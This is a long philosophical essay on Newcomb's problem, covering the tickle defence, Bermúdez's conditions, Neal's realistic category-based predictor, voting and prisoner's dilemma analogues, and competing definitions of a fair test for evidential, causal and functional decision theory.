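Bas van Fraassen found a case that defeats both ratifiability and the tickle defence. Two prisoners who reason alike face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may slip, choosing to defect but ending up cooperating, or the reverse. Their slips are correlated, though neither causes the other. A prisoner can know all of their own beliefs, desires and decisions and still be unable to foresee a slip, so the act remains evidence about what the other prisoner does.

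The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that a person who decides to two-box slips one time in 20 and takes only the opaque box, and that the predictor foresees half of these slips. Given the decision to two-box, the chance of the million is 0.5 if they slip and, say, 0.1 if they don't. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so two-boxing is no longer ratifiable. If slips in the other direction are equally predictable, one-boxing is ratifiable instead.

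Eells and Sober answered that a chooser should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. They argued that standards of rational choice don't apply to someone who expects their act to match the outcome however they deliberate. They added that the standards apply less as the slips become more biased, so EDT's failures matter less too. Armendt accepts this only for the extreme case, where deliberation has no effect on what the person does. The example with the boxes is far from that extreme, because the person carries out 19 decisions in 20. Decision theory should have advice for someone with that much control, and even a small bias in the slips can leave EDT and CDT recommending different acts.

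### What choosers know about their motives

Lewis raised a more general objection in 1981. He granted that the tickle defence works for fully rational people, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may face a moderate version of Newcomb's problem because something besides their beliefs and desires influences their choices, or because they cannot tell how strong those beliefs and desires are.

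A small change to the smoking table illustrates the first reason. Of the 500 people with the urge, 300 have the lesion. Suppose the lesion also weakens their resolve without their noticing, so that 270 of them smoke, compared with 130 of the 200 who have the urge but no lesion. The group still has 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers, but now 67.5 per cent of the smokers have the lesion, against 30 per cent of the non-smokers. For someone who knows about their urge, EDT values smoking at −57.5 and abstaining at −30, so it recommends abstaining again. The urge no longer screens off the act from the lesion, because the lesion also affects smoking by weakening resolve.

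Huttegger replies to Lewis that we should compare decision rules at their best, with users who can supply what each rule needs. CDT is demanding too, since its users have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relations. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. A chooser might therefore have the necessary self-knowledge without being able to put it into words.

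Bermúdez argues that the knowledge the chooser needs is part of the problem itself. Newcomb's problem is supposed to be a dilemma for the chooser, so it isn't enough for an outside observer to notice that EDT and CDT disagree. The chooser must be able to work out both recommendations, which requires knowing their own probabilities and utilities and knowing that they maximise expected utility. In the smoking case, the chooser can already tell from the payoffs that they like the idea of smoking.

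This deals with Lewis's second reason, because a person who cannot tell how much they value a million dollars cannot do EDT's calculation, and so cannot feel the conflict as philosophers describe it. It does not deal with the first, because a chooser may know exactly what the money is worth to them and how likely they think each forecast is, but not know what else affects their choice or which facts about them the predictor used. The smoker with weakened resolve can do both calculations correctly, and the rules still disagree.

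### Bermúdez's conditions and his challenge

Bermúdez used the tickle defence against the medical examples, and also against an economic one about the money supply and the public's expectations. In his 2018 essay he set five conditions for a Newcomb problem, which for the boxes amount to this:

1. Two-boxing pays more than one-boxing, whichever forecast the predictor made.
2. One-boxing after a forecast of one-boxing pays more than two-boxing after a forecast of two-boxing.
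3. Neither option has any causal influence on the forecast.
4. The forecast depends probabilistically on the option, so that one-boxing makes a forecast of one-boxing more likely and two-boxing makes the other more likely.
5. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing.

The fifth condition does not follow from the other four. A predictor with R = 0.5004 satisfies the first four, but the expected value under EDT is $500,400 for one-boxing and $500,600 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. The first three conditions are easy to meet because they concern only the payoffs and the order of events. Screening off makes the fourth condition fail, and the fifth then fails too.

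Bermúdez ends the essay by asking for a fully described decision problem that satisfies the conditions, and a convincing explanation of how a rational chooser could have the conditional probabilities they require. Neal quotes this challenge and tries to meet it with detailed scenarios of his own. A judge should ask for the same explanation, because stipulating that R = 0.9 for an informed chooser makes the rules disagree on paper but doesn't show what the chooser could know that would justify the figure.

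Some of the dispute over whether Newcomb problems exist is about words. Gallow notes that contributors to one volume define the problem differently, and that Bermúdez does not deny that people face the choices others offer as examples. Calvinists face such a choice with every temptation if they believe that God settled their fate long ago and that resisting temptation is a sign of salvation. Bermúdez would deny only that this is a Newcomb problem, because he thinks EDT and CDT agree about it. Joyce's definition also implies that the rules disagree, but it adds other requirements, including that the chooser is certain a particular brain state goes with each act. Two writers can therefore describe a choice in the same way and still disagree about whether it is a Newcomb problem.

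Agreeing on a definition would leave the factual question of whether the act is still evidence once the chooser knows what they can readily find out. According to the tickle defence, it is not, but people who use the defence draw different conclusions from this. As Gallow notes, Eells offered it as a defence of EDT, not as an argument that Newcomb problems don't exist. Whichever conclusion one prefers, a test case in which the act is not evidence gives no reason to choose between EDT and CDT.

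Reuben Stern argues that people who think they should two-box should also think that they may be choosing in a way the predictor cannot foresee. He takes the debate between EDT and CDT to be about the nature of choice. Gallow accepts that EDT recommends two-boxing to anyone who can choose unpredictably, but CDT recommends it to everyone, predictable or not. The two rules therefore still differ in principle, although they give different recommendations only when the chooser expects to be predictable.

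### What a track record tells the chooser

Horgan, in *Essays on Paradoxes*, treats the chooser's act-independent knowledge of the predictor's success as the essential feature of the problem. The chooser knows in this way either that the act will match the forecast, in the extreme version, or that a match is extremely probable, in the ordinary version.

Horgan uses the extreme version to argue for one-boxing. The chooser cannot make the forecast wrong but can take either one box or two, so they have the power to leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,000, and should prefer the million. The argument for two-boxing also rests on the chooser's power, since the contents are fixed and, whatever they are, the chooser can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Horgan finds no way to decide between the two arguments and concludes that the ordinary idea of practical rationality contains standards that can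 conflict.

The blogger who denied that anyone could rationally believe they were in Newcomb's problem was attacking this kind of knowledge. The blogger considered only two ways to get it, knowing both the forecast and the act or knowing a law that connects them.

A track record is a third source. In Gallow's version of the story, the predictor has played with thousands of people and been right about 60 per cent of the time, equally often for each choice. Let q now stand for a new player's probability of one-boxing. If the record applies to them, the chance of a match is

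0.6q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6,

whatever q is. The player needs no evidence about which act they will perform. They do need the two accuracy rates to be equal. With a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone, the chance of a match is 1 − q, and the player cannot say how likely a match is without first estimating what they will do.

So the objection fails as a general claim, but it is correct about some choosers. Take someone in the population of 1,000 who knows that they lean towards one-boxing and that the predictor forecasts from leanings. For them, the forecast is right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box, so the chance of a match is q. The 90 per cent record is no longer useful to them, because it is averaged over people with different leanings. Because they know their own leaning, their act is no longer evidence about the forecast, and what they know about the predictor's accuracy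 is no longer independent of their act.

The record would have to come from players who knew as much about themselves as the new player does. Suppose that, before choosing, 500 people examined their motives and reported a leaning towards one-boxing. Of these, 300 one-boxed, and the predictor was right about 180 of them. The other 200 two-boxed, and the predictor was right about 120 of them. Among people who knew they had this leaning, then, the predictor was 60 per cent accurate for each choice. A new player who knows she has the same leaning has a 0.6 chance of the million given one-boxing and a 0.4 chance given two-boxing. EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000, so it recommends one-boxing, while CDT still recommends two-boxing.

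Knowing the leaning makes this player more confident of one-boxing but does not change the chance that the prediction matches the choice. Neal's condition on what a chooser knows covers even an early inclination towards one box and the moment at which they recall Nozick's arguments for taking both. Nobody could sort a record by every such fact, but the sorting should at least cover the facts on which the tickle defence relies, namely the players' beliefs, their desires and how far they have got in deliberating. If the accuracy rates remain as high after that sorting, the predictor must be using something that the players' self-examination misses, and anyone who wants to answer Bermúdez fully would have to explain what it is.

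## Building a realistic case

Neal answers Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor who knows little about any one chooser's mind but has good data on how similar people choose. The setup needs only existing technology. He doubts anyone will ever run the experiment, for practical, ethical and financial reasons, but a scenario that could happen is enough for his purpose.

He imagines a building with two rooms. In the first, the predictor examines a participant, perhaps measuring their height or brain volume, and may also look up their school grades or place of birth. The examination must not harm them or change how they think. The predictor then fills the boxes, and the participant goes to the second room to decide.

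Most of the case depends on the condition that R must still be correct for the individual chooser. Let C be the event that the forecast is right, A the option chosen, and B everything the participant knows that might bear on how predictable they are. For both options,

Pr(C | A & B) = R.

B includes anything the participant knows about the predictor's method. Neal allows small departures from R because no real case could meet that condition exactly.

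### A quiz show that fails

Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing, imagine a quiz show in which an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99 per cent accuracy. A single working parent one-boxes and wins $1 million while a group of philosophy students scoffs. Their classmate, who plays next, says Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

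The story seems meant to mock two-boxers, but Neal points out that the student can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. She knows the one fact that Cassandra used, and she can infer from her friends' scorn how philosophy students choose. The forecast is almost certainly right if she two-boxes and wrong if she one-boxes. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

To repair the story, Neal supposes that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her classmates think. Her choice is then evidence of how philosophy students choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, she may doubt that Cassandra's record with philosophy students applies to her. The case works only for someone who considers themselves typical of a group but doesn't know how its members choose.

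### Forecasting from categories

Groups differ on average in almost everything. Philosophy students, for example, probably differ from other people in their backgammon skill and in how often they one-box. Broad groups contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so Neal's predictor combines attributes to define narrower groups. One might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. An attribute can help predict the choice without influencing it. Height, for instance, helps if it indicates sex and men and women choose differently.

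The predictor needs to know what share of the population falls into each category and what share of each category one-boxes. It can find the category sizes by counting, but asking people what they would do is a poor guide to what they do when the money is real. Neal's predictor therefore falsely tells a sample of people that it already has some accuracy R, bribes others to pose as satisfied past players, and records what the sample chooses. If the data don't support R, it tries a new sample with a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it announces. The first real players may need false evidence too, but later players can rely on a true record.

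This search might fail. People who hear that R is 0.7 might behave in a way that makes only 0.65 attainable, people who hear 0.65 might make only 0.6 attainable, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this unlikely, because a less accurate predictor may tempt more people to two-box but gives them little reason to become less predictable.

The predictor also has to be equally accurate for both choices. In one of Neal's examples, scaled here to 1,000 people, the data are:

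| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Category 2 (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecast the more common choice in each category, it would be correct for 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89 per cent). To equalise the rates, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and for a random 13.9 per cent of category 1. It would then be correct, on average, for 116 of the one-boxers and 654 of the two-boxers, or 77 per cent of each group. No other method of forecasting from these categories gives a higher accuracy that is equal for both groups.

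In another example, the predictor reaches 94 per cent accuracy. Of 1,000 people, 900 belong to a category where everyone two-boxes, and 40 of the remaining 100 one-box. To reach that accuracy, the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94 per cent of that hundred, even though most of them two-box.

These figures come from invented data, so they don't show whether real categories differ enough for the method to work this well. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a 1992 experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed, and the stakes were around a dollar. 65 per cent of the participants one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right for 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers.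 As Neal notes, they picked the rule using the same 40 people, so these rates are probably too high. But EDT would recommend one-boxing even if the rule were only 55 per cent accurate.

### What the chooser can infer

If a participant knows their category but not how its members choose, their own choice is an observation of one member. If they one-box, the category is more likely to contain many one-boxers, and so the predictor, which has the data, is more likely to have forecast one-boxing. A single observation would normally be weak evidence, but the participant also knows that the predictor achieves accuracy R, which is possible only if the categories differ a good deal in how their members choose.

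Neal calculates what participants should believe at several levels of knowledge. In most of the examples below, the participant first treats every rate of one-boxing as equally likely, then rules out the rates that would make R = 0.7 unattainable.

| What the participant knows | Chance the forecast is right, given one-boxing | Chance the forecast is right, given two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Their category, and the probability p that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it | p | 1 − p |
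| All the data and forecasting probabilities, but not their own category | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Their category, when both are the same size | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| That they are in the larger category (80 per cent of people) | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| That they are in the smaller category (20 per cent of people) | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| That they are in the smaller category, with a prior expectation that most people in both categories two-box | 0.769 | 0.287 |

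In the top row, the participant's act is no evidence about whether the million is there, because the probability is p whatever they do. Someone who doesn't know their own category can know everything else about the method and still satisfy the condition exactly. It is hard to imagine a participant not knowing their category if it depends on age, but easy if it depends on brain volume or a gene variant. A participant who knows their category but not the categories' sizes can also satisfy the condition, provided nothing in their beliefs distinguishes one category from another.

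The bottom row clearly fails Neal's standard, but EDT and CDT still disagree there. The chance of the million is 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, and that gap of 0.056 is much larger than the 0.001 EDT needs to recommend one-boxing. Neal's condition keeps the case close to the original story, but a much weaker condition is enough if the case only has to make the two rules disagree.

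Neal acknowledges that private knowledge is a more serious threat. Someone who thinks of a seemingly brilliant new argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it. Neal represents private facts as a second set of categories, such as having read Nozick's paper or having developed a headache while thinking. The condition still holds if the participant has no idea which choice these facts favour or how common they are. In his example, when a participant knows that only one person in five shares some private fact, the chance of a correct forecast falls from 0.7 to 0.562. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow.

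That treatment suits a headache, but a participant who leans towards one-boxing knows which choice the leaning favours. Suppose that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for all 500 people in one category and two-boxing for all 500 in another. In the first category 400 people lean towards one-boxing, in the second 100 do, and nine in ten people follow their leaning in both categories. The forecast is right for 74 per cent of one-boxers and 74 per cent of two-boxers. But among those who lean towards one-boxing, 80 per cent have the million whether they one-box or not. Once people notice their leaning, their choice gives them no further evidence about the million, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

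The rules disagree again if the category also affects how people's deliberation ends. Suppose 380 of the 400 people in the first category who lean towards one-boxing go on to one-box, but only 70 of the 100 in the second do. For someone with this leaning, the chance of the million is now 84 per cent given one-boxing and 40 per cent given two-boxing. Ahmed makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma. Two people may share an unpredictable way of deliberating, and neither can find out where it leads except by deciding.

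This supplies the explanation Bermúdez asked for. The predictor's data record the choices people finally made, and a person who is still thinking can't learn their own final choice by examining their beliefs and desires. The explanation assumes that categories influence the later stages of deliberation as well as the initial leaning. That is plausible for a category like education, but Neal has no measurements to confirm it.

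### One forecast for everyone

In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. It puts the million in every opaque box if more than half of the population would one-box, and in none otherwise. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R. With R = 0.8, someone who considers 80 and 20 per cent equally likely, and sees themselves as typical, can use Bayes's rule:

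Pr(80 per cent one-box | one-boxing) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, two-boxing gives a 0.8 chance that the boxes are empty. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, while CDT recommends two-boxing as usual.

An outside observer would see a predictor that is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other, but the participant still has the probabilities that Newcomb's problem requires. Within any one population, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though the two-boxers expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich.

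Participants will know their category here because there is only one. Neal would therefore choose a population that nobody has much of an opinion about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week, rather than a class of students who know each other.

### Near-perfect accuracy

Neal doesn't think categories could make a predictor almost certain to be right, because a choice may depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. He argues that the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail to reach an accuracy of 0.9999. Present technology is far from this, and quantum physics rules out an exact copy, though a close one might be enough.

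He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A detailed simulation would then be conscious, and participants could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. For the real person, one-boxing loses $1,000. For the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

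0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. CDT gives the same recommendation for any chance of being the simulation above about one in 1,000, not just a half.

The calculation assumes that a simulated participant would want the real one to get the money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation to be indifferent, since it has the same thoughts as the real person and can't know which of the two it is. People who reject functionalism can avoid his conclusion by insisting that they know they are not simulations. Neal would then treat the forecast like one based on categories, and CDT would recommend two-boxing. It is also debatable whether the simulation case is still Newcomb's problem, because participants can't be sure that the boxes are already full or empty.

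A predictor may be able to achieve near-perfect accuracy without simulation. If every participant had defended one-boxing or two-boxing in print for 30 years, a predictor could be extremely accurate by reading their work. But the participants would also know their own views, so their choice would give them almost no new evidence about the prediction, and EDT would recommend two-boxing. A judge who wants EDT and CDT to disagree is better off with a moderately accurate predictor than with the almost infallible one in the usual story.

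### Whether two-boxing is right

Someone can accept the construction and still think one-boxing is rational. The construction shows that a person could face a choice on which EDT and CDT disagree. Neal's further argument that CDT is right about that choice depends on intuitions about a series of cases.

Neal begins with the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. He then supposes that everyone wants to smoke equally and knows that smoking doesn't cause the disease, but that the lesion makes people more likely to use a rule such as CDT. People can't detect the lesion by noticing an unusual urge to smoke, so the decision to smoke is evidence of it, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal still thinks the person should smoke. He also favors taking both boxes in the impersonal problem, and finally in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who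 uses categories. In his view, people hesitate over the boxes because they can't picture the countless influences that might link their choice to the forecast. Two-boxing would be better whichever of those influences were at work, so he concludes that it is better even when nobody knows which they are.

Ahmed and Eells both deny that a lesion could work through decision rules. Ahmed argues that a lesion that promotes smoking would do so even among people who had never heard of the correlation, who would have no reason to apply EDT and CDT differently. Eells argues that rational people all use the same rule. Neal replies to Ahmed that everyone in the story could know about the correlation, and to Eells that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can hold mistaken views about decision rules for decades.

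A defender of EDT can accept that the case is possible and still reject Neal's intuition about it. Agreement about the ordinary smoking lesion case may depend on the urge to smoke, which this version lacks. Neal suggests that the debate should focus on this case because it is simpler than the version with boxes. The disagreement doesn't matter for admissibility, since a critic who wants to use Newcomb's problem against CDT needs a possible case as much as Neal does.

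The construction also changes what the test shows about FDT, because a predictor who uses categories has no model of the participant's decision procedure. Neal is unsure whether FDT would then recommend two-boxing, or whether its users should imagine that the earlier participants' choices change along with their own, an idea he finds extravagant. If FDT does recommend two-boxing, its advice differs from EDT's in the realistic case, though the two give the same advice in the usual story, where the predictor models the chooser.

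### Voting among like-minded people

Ahmed suggests that voting in a large election resembles Newcomb's problem. One vote almost never changes the result, so a selfish person seems to have no causal reason to spend an hour voting. But voting may be evidence that people with similar views will vote too, which is a reason to vote under EDT.

In Neal's example, other people's votes take the place of a prediction, as in the impersonal problem. A policy passes only if more than half of all eligible voters vote for it. Suppose that a supporter thinks the share will be either 55 or 45 per cent, with equal probability, and regards their own behaviour as typical. The policy then has a 0.55 chance of passing if they vote and a 0.45 chance if they stay at home. If the policy is worth $1,000 to them and voting costs $20, EDT recommends voting because the difference in probability is worth $100, while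 CDT recommends staying at home.

Better information about turnout would remove this disagreement. If the possible shares were 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, the evidence would be worth only $2 by the same calculation, and a voter who knew the exact share would learn nothing by voting. The voter may also not be typical. Most people vote out of habit or duty, so the vote of someone who first works through EDT's reasoning is weak evidence of what they will do.

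Neal cites work by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan on voters who care about others. In a larger electorate, one vote is less likely to be decisive, but more people benefit if it is, so voting can be worthwhile for these voters on causal grounds alone. Voting may therefore be the right choice for an altruistic voter under both EDT and CDT.

Evidence can also count against voting. Neal describes a conscientious liberal in an electorate where most conscientious people are conservative. If the liberal's decision is evidence only of what other conscientious people will do, voting is evidence against a liberal win. EDT therefore recommends staying at home even if voting takes no effort, while CDT recommends voting if the effort is small enough.

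### The prisoner's dilemma with a similar partner

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, because a partner who reasons the same way can serve as a predictor. Neal gives a version with the same sums as Newcomb's problem. Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. Before leaving the country, each can secretly cancel the other's payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Whatever Sue does, Alice gets $1,000 more by cancelling.

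Sue isn't trying to predict Alice, and her choice would match any similar embezzler's equally well. Neal therefore thinks the dilemma is closer to his impersonal problem than to the boxes. EDT recommends leaving the payment alone even if Alice and Sue are only slightly similar. Suppose Alice knows as much about such people as if she had watched 2a of them choose and half had cooperated. Her own choice then changes the chance that Sue cooperates by 1/(2a + 1), which is more than 0.001 unless 2a is about 1,000 or more.

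Self-knowledge need not screen off the act, for the reason Ahmed gives about shared deliberation. But as Neal notes, Alice must not fully know the influences she shares with Sue. If she knew the rate at which people like them cooperate, she would learn nothing about Sue from her own choice.

Bermúdez rejects Lewis's comparison, arguing that it removes the outcomes that make the dilemma puzzling, presumably those in which one player cooperates and the other defects. But those outcomes remain possible if the match is imperfect, just as wrong forecasts do in Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez also argues that the dilemma is a strategic choice, in which by definition neither player knows what the other will do. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, since it doesn't settle what Alice should do or show that EDT and CDT agree about her case. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*,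 also holds that Bermúdez's argument against Lewis is unsound. Whatever we call the case, EDT and CDT can recommend different choices in it if Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's.

Real partners rarely fit the description. Alice must not care about Sue, worry about revenge or her reputation, or expect to face this choice again. If she valued Sue getting the million more than getting $1,000 herself, leaving the payment would also be the right choice under CDT. The best real candidates are strangers with similar backgrounds who meet only once, but they have less reason than old friends to think they reason alike.

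### Being read by other people

People's faces, voices and reputations constantly reveal how they are likely to behave, and others act on these signs. This can make Newcomb problems seem to be everywhere. Employers, lenders and friends are real predictors, and they probably do better than chance. When the stakes are high, a slight advantage over chance would be enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

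Many of these situations fail for other reasons. Suppose that a man lends his car to a neighbour who looks like someone who will refill the tank. When she decides whether to refill it, she already has the car, so her decision tells her nothing about whether he trusted her. This is like Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where EDT and CDT agree. (FDT may not, since Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend one-boxing even then.)

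In other cases, the decision comes early enough to influence the prediction. A job applicant who decides the night before to speak boldly may look more confident when she walks in, and CDT can recommend that decision because of this effect. If shyness causes both her nervous look and her timid answers, and she knows she is shy, she already has evidence before she answers that she made a poor first impression, and her answers provide no further evidence of it.

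A better test case needs a judgement that is fixed and hidden before the person starts deliberating. Suppose a manager writes a sealed reference on Monday, based on her impression of whether an assistant will finish a dull task on Friday when nobody will check. By Friday the assistant can't change the reference and hasn't seen it. Finishing the task is evidence of a good reference only if the manager noticed something on Monday that the assistant didn't know about himself. To find out, a researcher would have to compare assistants who reported the same intentions on Monday and see whether those who finished the task had received better references than those who didn't.

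## Checking that the case does not punish a rule as such

When two rules recommend different choices, their users usually get different sums, and those who get less may say that the case was rigged. Defenders of CDT have long said something like this about Newcomb's problem. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the "Why Ain'cha Rich?" argument by saying that if a good predictor pays generously for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) quotes this answer and puts the complaint more bluntly, saying that the predictor might as well pay people for believing that the sky is green.

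Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the predictor pays for a forecast of one-boxing, whatever the reasons behind the choice, so this complaint is false if it means that the predictor looks for irrational people and pays them. He thinks Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant only that one-boxing is irrational and that the predictor happens to pay for it, which does not accuse the predictor of bias. Greene adds that anyone who judges rationality by the effects of single acts should accept that rational people end up poorer here. Wolfgang Schwarz describes such a view of a version with transparent boxes, where most of those who rationally take both leave with $1,000.

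In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat the complaint as a charge of unfairness and object that it assumes what it has to prove. If a rule gives bad advice in other cases, a bias towards irrational people may explain its success in one case. EDT might be such a rule, since it seems to give the wrong advice in the smoking lesion problem. But FDT recommends smoking as well as one-boxing, so that problem is no evidence against it, and a critic has to argue directly that one-boxing is irrational.

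The usual direct argument for two-boxing is that refusing the extra $1,000 can't fill a box, just as refusing to smoke can't remove a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT itself treats the two cases differently if the chooser is offered a contract early enough. Before the prediction, a CDT user would sign a binding contract to one-box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same person would turn down a contract not to smoke, because signing would do nothing to prevent cancer. So the predictor, unlike the lesion, responds to what people are going to do. A two-boxer can grant this difference and still say that it stops mattering once the boxes' contents are fixed.

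### Rigging a problem against any rule

It is easy to build a problem that really is biased. Let X be any decision rule. Offer people a choice between $10 and $20, and give an extra $1,000,000 to everyone who does not use X:

payoff = amount chosen + $1,000,000 if the chooser's rule is not X.

A user of X gets at most $20, while someone whose rule is to take the smallest sum available gets $1,000,010. Since X can be any rule, no rule earns the most in every possible problem, and every rule would fail a payoff test that allowed all problems.

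Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who hates the users of some rule Q. It inspects each person before they choose, leaving the opaque box empty if they use Q and putting $1,000,000 in it if they don't. Everyone then takes both boxes, because the contents don't depend on how many boxes anyone takes. Quenya, who uses Q, ends up $1,000,000 poorer than those who don't, although she made the same choice.

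A problem can also favour a silly rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most situations but very well if a reliable predictor rewards the people who use it and punishes everyone else. In Yudkowsky's earlier version, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill the chooser's daughter unless the chooser picks a box by alphabetical order. The superintelligence monitors the chooser's thoughts, so taking box A to save her, rather than because A comes first, does not work.

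Someone who could rewrite their own decision rule would have a good reason to become an alphabetiser for the morning. Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes alphabetising rational or shows any fault in the person's previous rule. This concession is awkward for critics of CDT, who often point out that a CDT user would want to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. If wanting a different rule doesn't show a fault in the old one in the alphabet case, these critics have to explain how Newcomb's problem differs.

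### Three conditions for a fair test

Under Yudkowsky's condition, a problem is decision-determined if its mechanism, the procedure that works out what each person gets, uses nothing about the person except the choice they make, or are going to make, at some decision within the problem. The mechanism may also use random numbers and facts about the rest of the world. In Newcomb's problem, it uses the choice twice, once when the predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box and once when the person collects the money.

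He defines fairness by the mechanism because a record of results can mislead. Suppose vaccine B causes a month of illness in people with one genotype and a day of illness in people with another, but by coincidence only people with the first genotype have ever taken it. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week. The record then looks as if the outcome depends only on the choice of vaccine. The problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome of B also depends on genotype, and people with the second genotype who know all this would be foolish to take A. Conversely, if the predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time, two one-boxers may leave with different sums although the mechanism treats them identically.

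Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The second condition excludes a predictor who pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears to match or beat its rivals in all fair problems, provided that someone can make the notion of fairness precise.

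Greene calls a problem "theory-extensional" if its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the decision theory that the person uses. He compares a problem that lacks this property to a drug trial in which somebody poisons every patient who receives the drug. The placebo group will do better, but nobody can learn from this whether the drug works. Greene also requires the person to have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, so that a rule does not look worse because its users were misinformed or ran out of time.

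These conditions agree about the obvious cases and disagree about others. Applied literally, they give the following results:

| Problem | Decision-determined (Yudkowsky) | Fair (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Theory-extensional (Greene) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor equally accurate however people decide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bonus for not using CDT | No | No | No |
| A bonus for being tall | No | No | Yes |
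| A bonus for what one would do in a different problem | No | No | Yes |

Greene's condition is the easiest to satisfy because it forbids only one kind of favouritism. Yudkowsky's is strict enough to exclude Newcomb's problem as Nozick first stated it. Under Nozick's stipulation about coin tosses, someone who one-boxes because of a coin toss does worse than someone who one-boxes after thinking it through. Yudkowsky therefore assumes a predictor who is equally reliable however people reach their decisions.

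With that repair, all of these writers accept the problem as a test case for much the same reason. The predictor treats all one-boxers alike, whether they one-box because they use EDT, because they use FDT or because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. It also treats a CDT user the same as someone who two-boxes out of greed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor punishes two-boxers rather than rational people.

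### The realistic predictor

The most realistic version of the case does less well. Neal's predictor meets Greene's condition because it makes no reference to anyone's decision rule, but its forecast for each person depends on the category that person is in.

In Neal's example with 94 per cent accuracy, two new players who both use EDT and both one-box can have different prospects solely because they belong to different categories. The predictor always forecasts two-boxing for the larger category, so a player in it gets nothing. A player in the smaller category has a 94 per cent chance of $1,000,000.

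A CDT user who converted to EDT would stay in the same category, so converting would not put any more money in the box. In this respect the predictor is more like the lesion than like the predictor in the usual story. EDT and CDT still recommend different choices, so a critic can use the case as a counterexample to one of them. But one-boxers do better on average only because more of them belong to the category that the predictor favours. To fault a rule because its users end up poorer, a critic needs a predictor that is harder to build, one whose forecast would have been different if the person had used a different rule.

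### How the definition can decide the contest

Yudkowsky distinguishes decision-determined problems from a narrower class, action-determined problems, in which the mechanism responds only to acts the person has already performed. Most everyday choices are like this. For example, a button pays out after someone presses it, and nothing happens beforehand because of what they are about to press. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor acts on a choice the person has not yet made.

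No rule can do better than CDT on action-determined problems. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria, who knows the mechanism, works out what people who make each choice can expect to receive, and makes the choice with the best expected result. By construction, nobody systematically outperforms Gloria on these problems. Yudkowsky avoids claiming that this makes her rational.

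CDT cannot lose a fair test if "fair" means action-determined, but it loses Newcomb's problem if "fair" means decision-determined. Choosing one of these meanings without a separate reason therefore decides the result in advance. Yudkowsky admits that it is partly just to hold people responsible only for what they have actually done and not for what someone else expects of them.

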